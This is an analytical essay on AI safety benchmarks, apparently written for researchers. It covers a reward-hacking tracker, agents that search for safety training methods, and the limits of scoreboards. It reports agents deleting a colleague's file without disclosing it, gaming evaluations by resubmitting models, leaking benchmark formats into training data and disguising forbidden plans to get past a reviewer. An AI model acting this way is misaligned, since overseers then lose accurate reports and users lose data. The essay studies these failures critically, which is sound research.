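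The 53 percent matters more here than the model's score. Experienced safety researchers could not reliably agree on which of two proposals was better, and the 77 percent covers only the cases in which opinions were strong and the gap was wide. Vision researchers in 2012 disagreed about neural networks, but they could agree without discussion that a photograph showed a geyser. If safety experts disagree this much about which work is better, a single result is unlikely to convince all of them, let alone the rest of machine learning.

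The comparison is a little unfair to safety researchers. Judging a plan is harder than judging a finished result, and vision researchers were not good at picking promising projects either, as the doubts about ImageNet show. The proposals also came from one AI model, so many of them may have been about equally good. Some disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal, which discussion can fix. But machine learning researchers could tolerate disagreement about plans because a score would eventually show who was right. Many safety plans will never produce a score that everyone accepts.

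### Cheating as safety's ImageNet

Cheating by AI agents, or reward hacking, comes closest to having an accepted measure. It ranges from tampering with the program that scores a task to reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Gray Swan reports how often 20 models do this, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

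InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated most, in 62.8 percent.

The tracker shares several of the features that made ImageNet persuasive. An outside organisation runs it and keeps the test items private. The gap between the best and worst models is very large. Companies also have a commercial reason to improve, since customers don't want an agent that deletes a colleague's files or falsely reports that it has finished a job. In the earlier inequality, reducing cheating increases *b*, the benefit of a better product.

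Small gaps in the ranking mean much less. Faisal reports five repetitions of each variant of a scenario. If each scenario has only one variant, that makes 125 runs per model. The 3.3-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would then be about 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. In the British tests, the order was reversed, and OpenAI's models cheated more often than Anthropic's. Those tests used older models, different tasks and a different definition of cheating, so both rankings may be right.

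A bigger difference from 2012 is that nobody outside OpenAI can copy what worked. Other groups could rebuild AlexNet, but the tracker shows only that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheats in these scenarios, not which part of its training is responsible. The seven best models also all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the result confirms the strength of two incumbents. It could still embarrass their rivals into doing better, which would be useful even if the field's priorities stayed the same.

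### When machines enter the competition

Chen and colleagues come closer to the kind of research Hendrycks and Woodside wanted. They chose ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and invented claims. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents searched for training methods to reduce one failure at a time in small open models. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, which many university groups could afford.

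For each benchmark, the agents tried to raise

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall result was their geometric mean: multiply the *n* shares together and take the *n*th root. If a method closes 50 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 33 percent but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the rest. The researchers also threw out any method that significantly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

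The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. In each case the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly kept working in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, paid $150 an hour, spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. But a company can buy such a search for a few dollars an hour, so the comparison is still relevant to how safety research will probably develop.

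In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 percent on tests covering the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. Developers can easily adopt methods like these because they cost little and leave the model about as capable as before.

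When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests of the same failure. By contrast, what AlexNet learned from ImageNet had proved useful on other vision tests. A record score on one safety benchmark may therefore show only that somebody has learned to do well on that benchmark.

The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods (2.4 percent) and excluded these from the reported methods. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. In others, an agent copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent pursuing a high score more aggressively could manipulate the evaluation itself.

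This work also changes the case for turning safety into a competition. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted clear metrics so that thousands of machine learning researchers could join in. If AI agents can now improve almost any score someone defines, recruiting people to compete on benchmarks matters less than finding people who can decide what to measure and notice when a good score is misleading.

### What a scoreboard leaves out

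The easiest safety failures to score are common ones that people can recognise, such as cheating, flattery, compliance with harmful requests and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a document. Dangerous knowledge is also easy to test for, although testing alone does not remove it. Scores give much weaker evidence about rare failures and about how a model behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

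Some important failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet, or because they were too minor in earlier models to seem worth measuring. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict such failures from the history of earlier generations of models. That might help with gradual changes, but it would probably miss a failure unlike any that came before.

Other work produces arguments that people must judge. A company may have to decide whether an untested system is safe enough to run, or whether an experiment on a weak model is evidence about a strong one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry that when AI agents do this work, even without trying to sabotage it, their conclusions may look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developers would then be wrongly confident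 that their next model was safe. A higher benchmark score could increase that confidence without correcting the errors.

If the field counts only work that can be scored, researchers will have good reason to avoid these questions. A student who reduces sycophancy by ten points has a clear result for a conference paper, while one who spends a year finding a flaw in a company's safety argument may have trouble convincing reviewers that it matters. Machine learning conferences already favour the first kind of paper, and automated research will make such papers easier to produce.

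Scores can also gain legal force. Branford and Kraft note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be tested for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They also note that one benchmark for toxic language became an accepted standard despite its known biases. A regulator can easily check whether a model cheats in fewer than 5 percent of runs, but someone still has to decide whether 5 percent is acceptable for an agent that controls a power station. Someone also has to decide whether the company should build a more powerful agent before it understands why the first one cheats.
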